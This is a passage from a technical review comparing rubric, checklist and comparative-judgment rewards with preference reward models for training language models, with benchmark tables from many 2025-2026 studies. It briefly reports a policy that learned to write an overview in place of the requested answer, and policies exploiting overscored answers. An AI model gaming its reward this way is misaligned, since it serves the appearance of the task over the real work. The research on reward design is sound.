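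Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, address this loss without comparing answers. They borrow a model from educational testing that treats the verdicts as evidence about one underlying quality, $\theta$. In its standard form, the probability that an answer meets criterion $j$ is

$$P(z_j=1\mid\theta)=\sigma\big(a_j(\theta-b_j)\big),$$

where $b_j$ is the difficulty of the criterion and $a_j$ measures how sharply it separates better answers from worse ones. The estimate of $\theta$ depends on the verdicts through $\sum_j a_j z_j$. This is still a weighted sum, but the weights reflect how informative each criterion is instead of how important its author thought it was. With Qwen3.5-4B as the policy, the method scored 1.7 points above ordinary GRPO on average over four sets of rubric-graded tasks. It recovers some resolution, but it cannot credit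 a quality that no criterion mentions.

Comparing two answers might be more reliable than scoring each one separately. In 1927 the psychologist Louis Thurstone observed that people tell two things apart more reliably than they place one thing on an absolute scale. A judge who sees two answers side by side can also notice a difference that the rubric doesn't list.

### JudgmentBench

Yang and colleagues tested comparative judgment against rubric scoring on 30 legal tasks, such as revising an indemnification clause or outlining a reply brief. The tasks came from BigLaw Bench, owned by the legal AI company Harvey, whose legal experts had written and reviewed a rubric for each task. The judges were 51 lawyers with a median of ten years' experience. Eleven came from two large American law firms, and the data company Snorkel AI recruited the rest.

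For each task, a lawyer saw three answers of different intended quality. On some tasks the lawyer scored all three with the rubric, and on others the lawyer chose the better answer in each possible pair. No lawyer used both methods on the same task. The study collected 1,539 rubric scores and 1,530 comparisons.

The researchers then pooled the judgments on each task and measured how well the resulting order matched the intended one. The average rank correlation was 0.908 for comparison and 0.150 for rubric scoring. With three answers and no ties, the correlation is 1 for the correct order and 0.5 if two neighbours swap places, and random orders average 0. The pooled rubric scores therefore ordered the answers not much better than chance.

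The gap is much smaller for individual judgments. Lawyers comparing two answers chose the one with the higher intended quality 66.9% of the time, but gave it the higher rubric score only 54.2% of the time, counting ties as half. Pooling the lawyers' judgments widens the gap. If 17 lawyers vote independently and each is right 66.9% of the time, the majority is right about 93% of the time. Pooling helps rubric scores less if the rubric misses the intended differences, because every lawyer then makes the same error. The individual figures are more relevant to training, since a grader usually judges each answer only once.

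The "true" ranking came from the prompts, which asked Claude Opus 4.6 to write answers that were excellent, good or intermediate in six respects, including analytical depth, completeness and nuance. The researchers generated 50 versions at each level for each task. A lawyer with more than 30 years' experience considered the differences realistic, and GPT-5.4 preferred excellent answers to good ones in 69 of 100 pairs. Because the ranking reflects the quality requested, it is only indirect evidence of how good each answer was.

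The intended order also closely matches length. Excellent answers were typically about twice as long as intermediate ones, and always picking the longer answer would have matched the intended order 99.3% of the time. To test the effect of length, the team generated new versions of the weaker answers that were longer than the excellent ones, and 12 of the lawyers judged 300 of these altered pairs. Their preference for the excellent answer fell from 70.3% to 43.7%.

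Suppose length adds $L$ to the chance of choosing the excellent answer when it is longer and subtracts $L$ when it is shorter, while other differences add $Q$. Then

$$0.5+Q+L=0.703,\qquad 0.5+Q-L=0.437,$$

which gives $L=0.133$ and $Q=0.070$. At equal length, the lawyers would choose the excellent answer 57% of the time, so length accounts for about two thirds of their original advantage over chance. Some of that may be legitimate, because longer answers can contain more useful analysis. The team did not repeat the rubric scoring on the lengthened answers, so it is unclear how much of comparison's lead would survive.

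The results also give little support to the idea that comparison draws on tacit expertise. If tacit knowledge explained the advantage, the most experienced lawyers should have gained the most from comparing, but they gained the least. Those with at least 20 years' experience matched the intended order in 55.7% of comparisons, against 50.6% with rubrics. For lawyers with four to seven years, the figures were 74.3% and 55.5%. Yang and colleagues note that comparing may just be easier. It was also faster, with a median of 1.9 minutes per judgment against 4.7 for rubric scoring.

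The clearest evidence against the rubrics is that their criteria rarely separated the answers. When the team compared answers from two quality levels on the same positive criterion, the answers tied about three quarters of the time. In five rubrics the team examined more closely, 80% of the criteria matched one of the six prompted qualities, but most of those criteria concerned completeness. Other rubrics might therefore have done better.

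Comparison also beat rubric scoring for all eight language models the team tried as judges. Claude Opus 4.8 matched the intended order 89.0% of the time when comparing and 46.5% when scoring. GPT-5.4's rubric scores tended to reverse the order, largely because its deductions grew faster than its positive points. Without deductions, the share of tasks on which excellent answers outscored intermediate ones rose from 37% to 83%. The rubrics may not be at fault, since the deductions cover invented facts and irrelevant material, and a longer answer has more room for both.

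The result applies most directly to long documents for large American law firms. The tasks exclude criminal and family law, among other fields, and the study did not train a policy. It also does not show that unaided expert judgment is reliable. Nagl describes a 1968 study in which 17 American law professors graded the same essays without a scoring guide. The reliability of one professor's grades was 0.58, compared with 0.96 for the average of all 17. Nagl concludes that a rubric written for the task improves model graders' agreement with human graders more than any other measure.

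*LexRubric* (2026), another legal benchmark, fits that conclusion. Its model grader agreed with three legal experts on 79% of individual criteria, and Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.589. Graders can therefore apply legal criteria fairly consistently. JudgmentBench raises the separate question of whether the total score ranks the answers correctly.

### Counting what is wrong

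Some critics would keep separate scoring but drop the list of desired features. *When Rubrics Fail* (Ikezogwo, Seyfioglu and colleagues, 2026) considers tasks with many acceptable outputs and no ideal answer to derive criteria from. A rubric based on one good output may penalise others that are just as good. The possible errors are often fewer and easier to recognise, so the paper proposes a reward called Implicit Error Counting.

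The judge looks for errors in an output along several fixed dimensions and weighs them by severity. It gives each dimension a score from 0 to 1, with a short summary of the errors, and the reward is the average score. A further step rescales the rewards within each group of outputs, so that a strict or lenient judge affects the update less. Unlike a pitfall criterion, this judge can penalise a mistake that nobody predicted.

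The count is "implicit" because the judge does not have to list every error. The researchers also tried a version in which the judge listed them all and a formula converted the weighted count into a reward, but the lists were unstable. The judge might describe one fault in several ways and count it more than once, or find no faults in one image and many in a nearly identical one.

The experiments tested virtual try-on, an image task rather than a text one, in which a model edits a photograph so that the person wears a chosen garment. A sleeve of the wrong length is clearly an error, but fabric can hang in many acceptable ways. The team trained an image model with GRPO under each reward and then counted the remaining errors with a related method, so lower scores are better.

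| Reward | Garment laid flat | Garment worn by a model |
|---|---|---|
| None (before reinforcement learning) | 6.02 | 5.49 |
| Overall score | 5.37 | 5.28 |
| Rubric | 5.60 | 5.53 |
| Explicit error count | 6.03 | 5.72 |
| Implicit error count | 5.31 | 5.20 |

Rubrics did worse than a plain overall score in both settings, and for garments worn by a model, training with them left slightly more errors than no reinforcement learning. This supports the claim that a poor rubric can be worse than none. But the judge had to write these rubrics without a reference answer, so the result provides little evidence about rubrics based on expert answers. Implicit counting beat the overall score by less than 0.1 in each setting, though it kept its lead when a model from another family did the evaluation.

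An error-based metric may favour a model trained to avoid errors. In a check on 25 sets of images, the metric identified people's top choice 60% of the time, against 30% for rubrics and overall scores, but people did not judge the trained models. The team suggests creative writing as a possible next test. Text would pose a new difficulty, because an answer can avoid errors by leaving out substance, while a try-on image always has to show the garment.

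### Ranking answers against each other

GRPO already compares each answer with the others in its group, so a direct ranking suits it well. *Tournament-GRPO* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which is by a different team from JudgmentBench, obtains that ranking from a knockout tournament.

In the simplest version, the policy writes eight answers and the program pairs them at random. A judge picks the better answer in each pair, and the winner earns a point and advances. After seven comparisons, the champion has three points, the runner-up two, the losing semifinalists one each and the other four answers none. The program can repeat the tournament with new pairings and add up the points. It then rescales the totals so that the highest becomes 1 and the lowest 0. Every answer in the required format receives one more point. In another version, the judge sees four answers at a time and advances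 two.

The judge reads a rubric of five to seven criteria before each comparison, so the experiment tests how a judge should use a rubric but not whether it needs one. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to write research reports from web searches and evaluated it on Deep Research Bench, a test of such reports.

| Reward | First epoch | Second epoch |
|---|---|---|
| One overall score, guided by the rubric | 38.60 | 32.14 |
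| A score for each criterion, then a weighted average | 42.79 | 41.20 |
| Separate criterion scores with GDPO | 40.61 | 50.71 |
| Comparison of every pair | 46.25 | 50.57 |
| Best tournament | 52.28 | 55.09 |

The untrained model scored 32.13, so training for two epochs (passes through the training data) with an overall score brought no gain. The best tournament scored 4.38 points higher than the closest alternative, GDPO. This variant of GRPO normalises the scores for each criterion separately before combining them, and it did as well as comparing every pair. Much of the loss of resolution in ordinary rubric scoring may therefore occur when the program combines the scores rather than when the grader assigns them.

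The size of the tournament's lead is uncertain. Final scores ranged from 46.04 to 55.09 across ten tournament settings, more repetitions did not consistently help, and each result comes from a single training run. The tournament's general advantage is better supported. When another model evaluated first-epoch policies, all four tournament settings tested beat every alternative, and the best scored 43.06, against 35.50 for comparing every pair. The corresponding scores on HealthBench Professional were much closer, at 52.54 and 51.69.

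Tournaments also take longer than scoring answers separately. With three repetitions, training took 68 hours, compared with 11 for separate scoring and 89 for comparing every pair. The rescaling usually gives one answer a 1 and another a 0 even if all eight are about equally good, so the judge's arbitrary choices can have a large effect on training. Because of the rescaling, the reward also cannot be used to tell whether the policy is improving.

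### Criteria for the differences between two answers

Many advocates of rubrics accept that comparison is valuable and argue that criteria can make it better. The most developed version of this reply comes from Jia, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Open Rubric System*, a project led by Alibaba. Their system does not use a fixed rubric for each prompt. It starts from a meta-rubric, a set of general instructions for writing criteria, choosing their weights and handling unacceptable faults. The judge is an ordinary language model with no special training, and it handles each pair of answers in three steps:

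1. It identifies the important differences between the answers.
2. It writes weighted criteria for those differences, following the meta-rubric.
3. It compares the answers on each criterion, from -2 if the first is much worse to 2 if it is much better.

A program outside the judge then combines the verdicts:

$$s=\frac{\sum_k w_k v_k}{\sum_k w_k},$$

where $v_k$ is the verdict on criterion $k$ and $w_k$ its weight. Suppose the judge compares answer B from the sodium bicarbonate example, which recommends the dangerous dose, with answer D, which gives the safe dose and little else. It might give dose safety a weight of 6, the calculation 3 and attention to the severity of the acidosis 1. If B's verdicts are -2, 2 and 1, its score is $(-12+6+1)/10=-0.5$, so D wins. The original rubric preferred B. The outcome depends on these invented weights, but the example shows how criteria for one pair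 can concentrate on the difference that matters most.

Jia and colleagues improved the meta-rubric with an automated search. A second language model proposed additions, deletions and changes, and the search kept the versions whose judgments most often matched people's on about 2,000 pairs of answers. For particular domains, people also reviewed the judge's mistakes and approved further edits.

During training, the system picks one answer at random from each group and compares every other answer with it. For 16 answers, this takes 15 comparisons instead of the 120 needed to compare every pair. The system also adds or subtracts points for requirements that a program can check, such as a word limit. GRPO treats the resulting scores as points on one scale, even though the judge writes new criteria and weights for every pair.

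The team first tested how often the system chose the better of two answers on four benchmarks for reward models. It averaged 89.4% with a 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 judge, while the best preference reward model, which has only 8 billion parameters, averaged 84.3%. In a fairer comparison, with the same 8-billion-parameter base model for both, the Open Rubric System averaged 82.6% and the preference reward model 77.6%. However, the reward model was more accurate on two of the four benchmarks, including RewardBench v2.

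The researchers changed parts of the system one at a time to find out which ones mattered. The table gives accuracy on RewardBench v2 and on the Chinese part of PPE Preference, a set of human choices between models' answers.

| Version | RewardBench v2 | PPE Preference |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 90.7 | 82.3 |
| No separate step for identifying differences | 88.9 | 80.6 |
| Criteria written from the prompt alone | 86.2 | 75.5 |
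| Each answer scored separately | 86.1 | 76.2 |
| Original meta-rubric, before the search | 85.4 | 74.6 |

Comparison helped substantially in the ablations, where scoring answers separately lowered performance by 4.6 and 6.1 points. Writing criteria before seeing the answers lowered it by about as much, which supports the critics' doubt that an author can list everything relevant in advance. Refining the meta-rubric mattered slightly more than either. But the table does not include a judge that compares answers without any criteria, so it cannot show how much the criteria add to comparison alone.

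In the final experiment, the team trained the same policy with three rewards. Its average score on five public tests was 68.4 with a preference reward model, 69.4 when the new system scored answers separately and 71.3 when it compared them. More than two thirds of the gain from 68.4 to 71.3 came from JudgeMark-v2, a test of how well a model judges writing, where the policy's score rose from 43.8 to 54.4. Its score on EQ-Bench, a test of emotional understanding, fell from 82.2 to 81.2. The team trained only one policy in this experiment and reported no margins of error, and the tests give little direct evidence about whether people preferred the policy's open-ended answers.

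Combining criteria with comparison also weakens one of the main arguments for rubrics, which is that experts can review a fixed rubric before training begins. Here they can review only the meta-rubric, because the judge writes the actual criteria during training. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that a judge seeing both answers may form an implicit preference. It could then write criteria to justify that preference.

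## Measured gains over preference reward models

A direct test of these arguments is to train the same starting model twice, once with a rubric reward and once with a preference reward model, and compare the resulting policies. Few researchers have done this. In their published results, rubrics usually lead by a few points on tests that spell out requirements for the answer. On tests of overall preference, the results for rubrics range from a clear loss to a clear win.

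### Checklists against off-the-shelf reward models

The most detailed comparison is in *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (Viswanathan, Sun and colleagues, 2025). Its method, Reinforcement Learning from Checklist Feedback (RLCF), uses 130,000 requests that people sent to chatbots. For each request, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct wrote a checklist by looking for ways in which sample answers failed, and gave each item a weight from 0 to 100. The policy, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, then wrote two answers to each request, and the 72B model graded them.

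The grader scored each answer from 0 to 100 on each checklist item, even though the items are yes/no questions. The researchers averaged 25 samples of each score to reduce random variation. For items that code can check exactly, such as whether a text contains three commas, the 72B model also wrote a small program. The researchers counted a pass as 100 and a failure as 0, then averaged this result with the grader's score. The reward was the weighted average over all items.

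Every checklist also included a fixed item, with full weight, for whether the answer addressed the request without irrelevant material and in a suitable tone. Viswanathan and colleagues added it because, in early experiments, the policy sometimes learned to write an overview of the answer instead of the answer.

The researchers kept about 52,000 pairs, the 40% in which the two answers differed most on at least one item. They marked the answer with the higher reward as chosen and trained the policy on these pairs with DPO.

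For comparison, they repeated the procedure with two published preference reward models, Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B and the 8-billion-parameter ArmoRM, keeping the 40% of pairs with the largest difference in reward. They also used the 72B grader without a checklist, again averaging 25 scores from 0 to 100. This last baseline matters because the grader is much larger than either reward model, so its size alone might have explained a gain.

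Three of the five tests set explicit requirements. IFEval requires formats that a program can verify, InFoBench divides each instruction into separate requirements, and FollowBench adds constraints to a request one level at a time. FollowBench's hard satisfaction rate is the share of answers that meet every constraint. The other two, Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval, measure overall preference as the share of prompts where a model judge prefers the policy's answer to GPT-4's. Each also has a version that corrects for the judge's bias towards longer answers or certain styles.

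| Test | Starting model | Skywork | ArmoRM | Grader without checklist | Checklists |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 77.3 | 76.0 | 76.0 | 75.2 | 78.6 |
| InFoBench | 78.1 | 82.0 | 83.5 | 76.1 | 84.1 |
| FollowBench, hard satisfaction | 71.4 | 69.5 | 70.4 | 70.3 | 75.3 |
| Arena-Hard | 51.3 | 55.1 | 50.8 | 51.0 | 54.6 |
| Arena-Hard, style-controlled | 42.8 | 50.3 | 46.4 | 44.4 | 48.4 |
| AlpacaEval | 33.5 | 44.8 | 37.6 | 28.8 | 36.2 |
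| AlpacaEval, length-controlled | 36.2 | 41.5 | 38.1 | 33.4 | 37.1 |

The abstract reports gains over the starting model of 4 points on FollowBench, 6 on InFoBench and 3 on Arena-Hard. Compared with the better of the two reward models on each test, checklists lead by 4.9 points on FollowBench, 2.6 on IFEval and 0.6 on InFoBench. They trail Skywork by 0.5 points on Arena-Hard and by 4.4 on length-controlled AlpacaEval. Only checklists improved on the starting model in every row, which is a narrower claim than the one in the paper's title.

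Each kind of reward did best on the tests that resemble it. FollowBench and InFoBench check an answer against a list of requirements, much as RLCF does in training. Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval compare the overall quality of two answers, which Skywork was trained to predict. Neither set of tests is neutral, so the choice between the two rewards depends partly on whether a developer cares more about following detailed instructions or about general appeal.

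The checklist itself seems to cause most of the gain on FollowBench. Without a checklist, the 72B grader produced a policy that scored below the starting model in six of the seven rows, so a large grader was not enough. Removing the small programs lowered FollowBench satisfaction from 75.3 to 73.8, still 3.5 points above the result for the grader without a checklist, so the programs were not the main cause either.

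On FollowBench, checklist training raised constraint satisfaction over the starting model by only 1.2 points at the first level, which has one constraint, but by 7.4 points at the fifth. The rewards differed most clearly on content constraints, which narrow what a valid answer can say. One prompt asks how recent economic data might affect interest rates and adds that the answer should consider inflation. On these constraints, the starting model scored 60.0, the policy trained with Skywork's reward model 52.8 and the checklist policy 66.4. Viswanathan and colleagues infer that training on checklists leads a policy to attend to the whole instruction, while training on other rewards may lead it to attend to only part.

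### Why more accurate reward models taught less

RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, measures how often a model gives the better of two answers to a prompt the higher score. In July 2025, Skywork ranked fourth on its leaderboard and ArmoRM 24th. On the reasoning pairs, Skywork was right 98.1% of the time, ArmoRM 97.3% and the checklist reward 88.5%. Yet the policies trained with Skywork and ArmoRM followed constraints less well than the policy trained with the checklist reward.

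Part of the gap is in areas that the five policy tests hardly cover. Checklists did worst on safety, which Viswanathan and colleagues did not design them for, scoring 71.4% against Skywork's 93.0%. On difficult chat pairs, which are closer to the policy's task, checklists scored 80.7%, above ArmoRM's 76.8% but below Skywork's 89.9%. This test also used a simpler kind of checklist, which the 72B model wrote without seeing sample answers. In training, checklists of that kind did not improve IFEval results.

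*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) offers a more general explanation. Accuracy depends only on the order of the scores, but the speed of training also depends on how far apart they are. Suppose four answers rank A, B, C and D from best to worst. One reward model scores them 0.53, 0.52, 0.51 and 0.50, which orders all six pairs correctly. Another scores them 1.0, 0.4, 0.6 and 0, which reverses B and C and gives an accuracy of 83%. If the update is proportional to an answer's distance from the average score, the second model's update towards A is 33 times as large (0.5 compared with 0.015). The paper proves that low variance in the rewards slows training however accurate the reward model is. It also shows that a reward model that works well for one policy can work badly for another.

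This result cannot fully explain the RLCF experiment, because DPO uses only the label for which answer was chosen. GRPO would also remove most of the difference in the example, since it divides by the standard deviation, which gives A an advantage of 1.34 under the first model and 1.39 under the second. In RLCF, the size of the scores mattered only when the researchers selected the 40% of pairs to train on.

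That selection may be important. In one example, a user asked for a sentence containing the word "dense", and the policy wrote two acceptable sentences. Skywork scored them 33.1 and 8.0, while the checklist grader gave them 97.3 and 96.6. In another example, the user asked for a Spanish translation of a greeting, and the policy wrote one correct answer and one jumble of fragments from several languages. Skywork scored these 25.5 and 0. The gap between its scores was therefore about as large for two acceptable sentences as for a correct translation and a failed one, and a filter that keeps the pairs with the largest gaps would rank the two pairs about equally. The 72B grader without a checklist gave both translations 100, so its scores provided no basis for reinforcing the correct one.

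These are selected examples, and the researchers did not measure how accurately each reward labelled the pairs it kept. RewardBench does not measure this either, because its answers come from sources other than the policy being trained. Accuracy on pairs of the policy's own answers, which are often similar, would be a fairer measure of a reward's value for training.

### Limits of the comparison

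Skywork and ArmoRM date from 2024, and the researchers used both as published. A developer relying on a preference reward model might train it on new comparisons of the policy's own answers. The detailed comparison also covers only Qwen2.5-7B. The final version of the paper adds that checklists improved Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and OLMo 2 7B Instruct, using answers that those policies had not written.

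In Viswanathan and colleagues' tests on the base version of Qwen2.5-7B, which had no instruction training, checklist rewards raised FollowBench satisfaction from 38.8 to 51.7, but ordinary fine-tuning on example conversations reached 55.8. The researchers note that IFEval scores varied moderately between their trained models, so the 2.6-point lead on that test may be partly due to chance.

Grading with 25 samples per score took 92 hours on eight H100 GPUs, about 30 times as long as the DPO training that followed. Using five samples cut this to 40 hours and gave similar results on IFEval and InFoBench, but less consistent gains on FollowBench. By comparison, a preference reward model needs only one pass over each answer.

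### Reward models trained to use rubrics

RLCF uses off-the-shelf language models to write and apply its checklists. Other researchers train models for both jobs on preference pairs, the same kind of data used to train preference reward models. This allows a closer comparison, because the checklist models and the preference reward model can learn from the same human choices.

In *OpenRubrics*, Liu, Xu and colleagues built a dataset of rubrics for about 35,700 prompts. They showed a language model each prompt with a preferred and a rejected answer and asked it to write criteria that explained the choice. Some criteria are hard rules from the prompt, such as a one-paragraph limit, and others are principles, such as sound reasoning or original expression. The model then used each rubric to judge the same pair, and the researchers discarded rubrics that led it to prefer the rejected answer.

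They used the remaining data to train two copies of Qwen3-8B. One learned to write a rubric from the prompt alone, and the other learned to choose between two answers given the rubric. Together the two form a reward model called Rubric-RM.

The abstract reports that Rubric-RM beats strong models of similar size by 8.4%, which is the percentage-point difference between average accuracies of 70.1% and 61.7%. The lower score belongs to RM-R1-7B, a reasoning reward model that learns from preference pairs but writes out its reasoning before it chooses an answer. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *RLBFF*, point out that RM-R1 also writes its own criteria before judging. The comparison is therefore between two ways of using criteria, and some of the gain may come from Rubric-RM's newer base model.

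Most of Rubric-RM's lead comes from tests of instruction following. On pairs from FollowBench, Rubric-RM was 19.8 points more accurate than RM-R1-7B. On HelpSteer3, a set of general preferences, the lead was only 1.8 points.

The same pattern appears when only the rubric changes. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite averaged 64.9% when it compared answers directly and 71.3% when it used rubrics from GPT-4.1 mini. Nearly half of that gain came from one measure of precise instruction following, where accuracy rose from 13.2% to 42.5%. The rubrics added 1.1 points on HelpSteer3, but they lowered the judge's score by 10 points on RewardBench's ordinary chat pairs and from 73.5 to 69.9 on medical answers.

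*OpenRubrics* does not include preference reward models in its accuracy comparison, but *CDRRM* (Liu, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tests several. The team used a 235-billion-parameter model to assess each answer in a pair on the relevant aspects of quality and to quote the words in the prompt and the answer that supported each assessment. The model then condensed the differences between the two answers into a short rubric. The team trained one Qwen3 model to write such rubrics after reading both answers and another to apply them, using only 3,000 examples for each.

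The table compares the accuracy of their 8-billion-parameter system with that of other reward models. RM-Bench varies the style of the answers, giving the more attractive style to the worse answer in hard pairs and to the better answer in easy pairs.

| Model | How it judges | RewardBench | RM-Bench, easy | RM-Bench, hard | RMB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | one overall score | 92.5 | 89.0 | 46.6 | 77.0 |
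| INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B | one overall score | 95.1 | 91.8 | 44.8 | 78.3 |
| BR-RM-Qwen-8B | written reasoning | 91.0 | 91.7 | 76.1 | 79.6 |
| CDRRM-8B | rubric, then reasoning | 92.0 | 90.0 | 81.0 | 83.2 |

On RewardBench, CDRRM-8B is slightly less accurate than the preference reward model of equal size, and the 70B preference reward model leads by three points. On the hard pairs, however, both preference reward models score below 50%, so they choose the better-styled but worse answer more often than not. This is direct evidence that preference reward models learn surface features.

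However, a model can avoid being swayed by style without using a rubric. BR-RM-Qwen-8B writes out its reasoning, but the CDRRM paper does not class it as rubric-based. It scores 29.5 points above the 8B Skywork model on the hard pairs, and CDRRM-8B scores another 4.9 points higher. Most of the improvement may therefore come from a newer base model and from reasoning before the verdict. Comparing a rubric judge with a model that outputs only a score attributes all of the improvement to the rubric.

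The team also tested Qwen3-8B as a judge, and it averaged 76.4% on the three benchmarks without a rubric, 79.0% with rubrics from a writer trained without the detailed comparison, and 85.8% with CDRRM's rubrics. The large gain may have little to do with the criteria, because the writer sees the answers before it writes the rubric. In one case, a company summary breaks off in the middle of a sentence, and the rubric requires a complete summary that is not "cut off mid-sentence", so it already contains most of the verdict. Jia and colleagues acknowledged a similar risk in their own system.

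Wang and colleagues at NVIDIA made one of the few comparisons in which both kinds of reward model learn from the same prompts and answers. They started with 40,821 prompts for which people had written short comments on two answers. A language model turned the comments into yes/no judgments on named principles, such as accuracy of information or code readability, and had to cite the passage that supported each one. The researchers kept a principle only if all the annotators for an answer had raised a similar point, which reduced 1.2 million judgments to about 100,000. In a small check, the majority of three volunteers agreed with 88.9% of the extracted judgments.

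A reward model trained to predict whether an answer satisfies a given principle can reportedly outperform a Bradley-Terry model trained on matched data. The best such model reached 86.2% on RM-Bench and 81.4% on JudgeBench, a test that concentrates on correctness. Both kinds of model were trained on the same number of prompts and answers, but the data for the principle-based model contained more information because it included human comments that give reasons. The gain may therefore come from richer human feedback, and a developer who has only preference labels could not reproduce it. The principles are usually one to three words long, so they are less specific than the criteria in a typical rubric.

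### When a rubric makes the judge worse

Kawabata and Sugawara (2026), in *C2*, tested whether rubrics still help reward models that already reason, without extra annotations. They trained Tulu3-8B-SFT and Qwen3-8B as reasoning reward models on 5,000 preference pairs, then gave each reward model rubrics written by the model it was trained from. Average accuracy on four benchmarks fell from 55.0% to 52.8% for Tulu3 and rose from 74.7% to 75.6% for Qwen3.

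These small averages combine large positive and negative effects. The researchers selected 300 hard pairs from RM-Bench for which GPT-5 had rated one of the model's rubrics good and another bad. GPT-5 rated the rubrics with the better answer already identified, so part of the measured effect may be an artefact.

| Rubric | Tulu3 | Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50.3% | 61.0% |
| Chosen at random | 48.3% | 62.4% |
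| Good | 58.5% | 74.7% |
| Bad | 39.6% | 49.3% |

The proposed remedy, C2, trains the judge to detect misleading rubrics. For each preference pair, the base model writes 16 rubrics, and the researchers measure how each one changes the model's probability of the correct answer. They keep the most helpful rubric and the most misleading one, and use these two to train the rubric writer with DPO. They train the judge with GRPO to choose the better answer and to label the rubric as helpful or misleading. If the judge labels a rubric misleading, the system discards it and generates a new judgment without a rubric.

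C2 averaged 58.3% with Tulu3 and 78.5% with Qwen3, gains of 3.3 and 3.8 points over the reasoning reward models trained on the same pairs. C2 uses about 2.5 times as much text per judgment, so Kawabata and Sugawara gave the reasoning model 2.5 times as many attempts and took a majority vote. C2 still led by about two to three points on RewardBench. This comparison is better evidence for rubrics than most of the others because the training pairs, the base model and the computation all match.

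Rubrics from a stronger model had a larger effect on the weaker judge. Rubrics from Qwen3-32B raised the Tulu3 reasoning model from 55.0% to 70.4%, far above C2's result. With Qwen3-8B as the judge, they gave 78.4%, about the same as C2. Earlier results from *CARMO* were consistent with this.

### From better judgments to better policies

The RewardBench results from RLCF are a reason not to treat accuracy as the final measure. CDRRM trained no policy, but the OpenRubrics group (Liu and colleagues) used Rubric-RM to choose between pairs of answers and trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the choices with DPO. Members of the same group later improved the method in *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026). They trained the rubric writer and the judge in turn with GRPO, rewarding both when the judge chose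 the answer marked as better in the preference data. Their system, Rubric-ARM, raised average accuracy on the reward benchmarks from 70.1% to 74.8%.

The table compares policies after one round of DPO with each reward.

| Test | Skywork | ArmoRM | Rubric-RM | Rubric-ARM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 76.0 | 76.0 | 79.5 | 80.4 |
| InFoBench | 82.0 | 83.5 | 83.0 | 83.7 |
| Arena-Hard | 55.1 | 50.8 | 52.9 | 57.8 |
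| Arena-Hard, style-controlled | 50.3 | 46.4 | 53.1 | 59.5 |
| AlpacaEval | 44.8 | 37.6 | 47.0 | 47.1 |
| AlpacaEval, length-controlled | 41.5 | 38.1 | 41.3 | 42.5 |

Rubric-RM closes the gap that RLCF left on tests of overall preference, averaging 48.6 across the four Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval measures, against 47.9 for Skywork. Rubric-ARM averages 51.7, and 60% of its lead over Skywork comes from the style-controlled version of Arena-Hard. Both rubric systems learned from preference pairs, which may be why they do better than RLCF's checklists on these tests. This suggests that developers can use criteria without losing the benefits of preference data.

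The figures in the table are only loosely comparable. Those for Skywork and ArmoRM come from the RLCF paper, so a different team trained and tested those policies. When the OpenRubrics group ran the InFoBench test, the starting model scored 76.0 instead of 78.1, and the published RLCF policy scored 81.5 instead of 84.1. These discrepancies are larger than the difference between any two columns in the InFoBench row. The filters also differed. Xu and colleagues kept a pair of answers only if the judge chose the same one in both orders.

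Liu and colleagues raised the starting model's HealthBench score from 21.6 to 23.8 using Rubric-RM, compared with 22.5 using ArmoRM. But part of Rubric-RM's medical training relied on preference reward models. The science and medical prompts had no preference labels, so the researchers used two such models to pick the best and worst answers, then trained the rubric writer and the judge on those choices.

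Kawabata and Sugawara's policy results are better controlled, although the baseline is again a reasoning reward model. With Tulu3 as the policy, the length-controlled AlpacaEval score rose from 12.8 to 19.0 with the reasoning model's choices and to 25.0 with C2's. With Qwen3, the corresponding scores were 37.4, 38.2 and 40.9. Qwen3, the stronger policy, gained less. The researchers attribute this to less variety among its answers, since a better judge has little to choose between if eight answers to a prompt are nearly the same.

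Creative writing remains difficult for all of these judges. Xu and colleagues tested several on WritingPreferenceBench, which contains pairs of writing samples that none of the models had trained on. Rubric-ARM picked the preferred sample 63.2% of the time, Rubric-RM 60.3%, and a 7B version of RM-R1 59.8%, compared with 50% for guessing.

### Comparisons while the policy learns

The policies in the previous table learned through DPO from pairs of answers collected in advance. Under GRPO, a policy has more opportunity to find answers that the reward scores too highly, so a small lead under DPO could grow, shrink or reverse.

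Of the studies discussed so far, only *Chasing the Tail* and the experiment by Jia and colleagues used a preference reward model in that kind of training. In *Chasing the Tail*, the best rubric reward led by 3.7 points in win rate. In the experiment by Jia and colleagues, which trained a policy with 235 billion parameters, the best rubric reward led by an average of 2.9 points over five tests.

Xu and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO. For each prompt, the policy generated a reference answer by always choosing the most probable next token, then sampled several other answers. The judge compared each sampled answer with the reference twice, once in each order. The sampled answer earned a reward of 1 if it won both comparisons, 0.5 if it won one and 0 if it lost both.

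| Test | Starting model | GRPO with RM-R1 | GRPO with Rubric-ARM |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval, strict, whole prompt | 72.5 | 73.6 | 76.2 |
| IFBench | 28.2 | 30.6 | 34.8 |
| AlpacaEval | 33.5 | 53.2 | 56.2 |
| AlpacaEval, length-controlled | 36.2 | 42.7 | 44.8 |
| Average over the three benchmarks | 46.8 | 52.3 | 55.4 |

Rubric-ARM leads RM-R1 by 3.1 points, and the lead is again larger on explicit constraints than on overall preference. The gain is 4.2 points on IFBench, which tests precise instructions, and 2.1 on length-controlled AlpacaEval. But RM-R1 also writes its own criteria, so the experiment is closer to a comparison of two rubric methods than to a test against a preference reward model.

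Rubric-ARM also shows that rubric grading can be faster than in RLCF. It judged 100 pairs in 33.5 seconds, while 7B versions of RM-R1 took 171 to 260 seconds because they write much longer reasoning. Xu and colleagues did not time a preference reward model, which would write no text.

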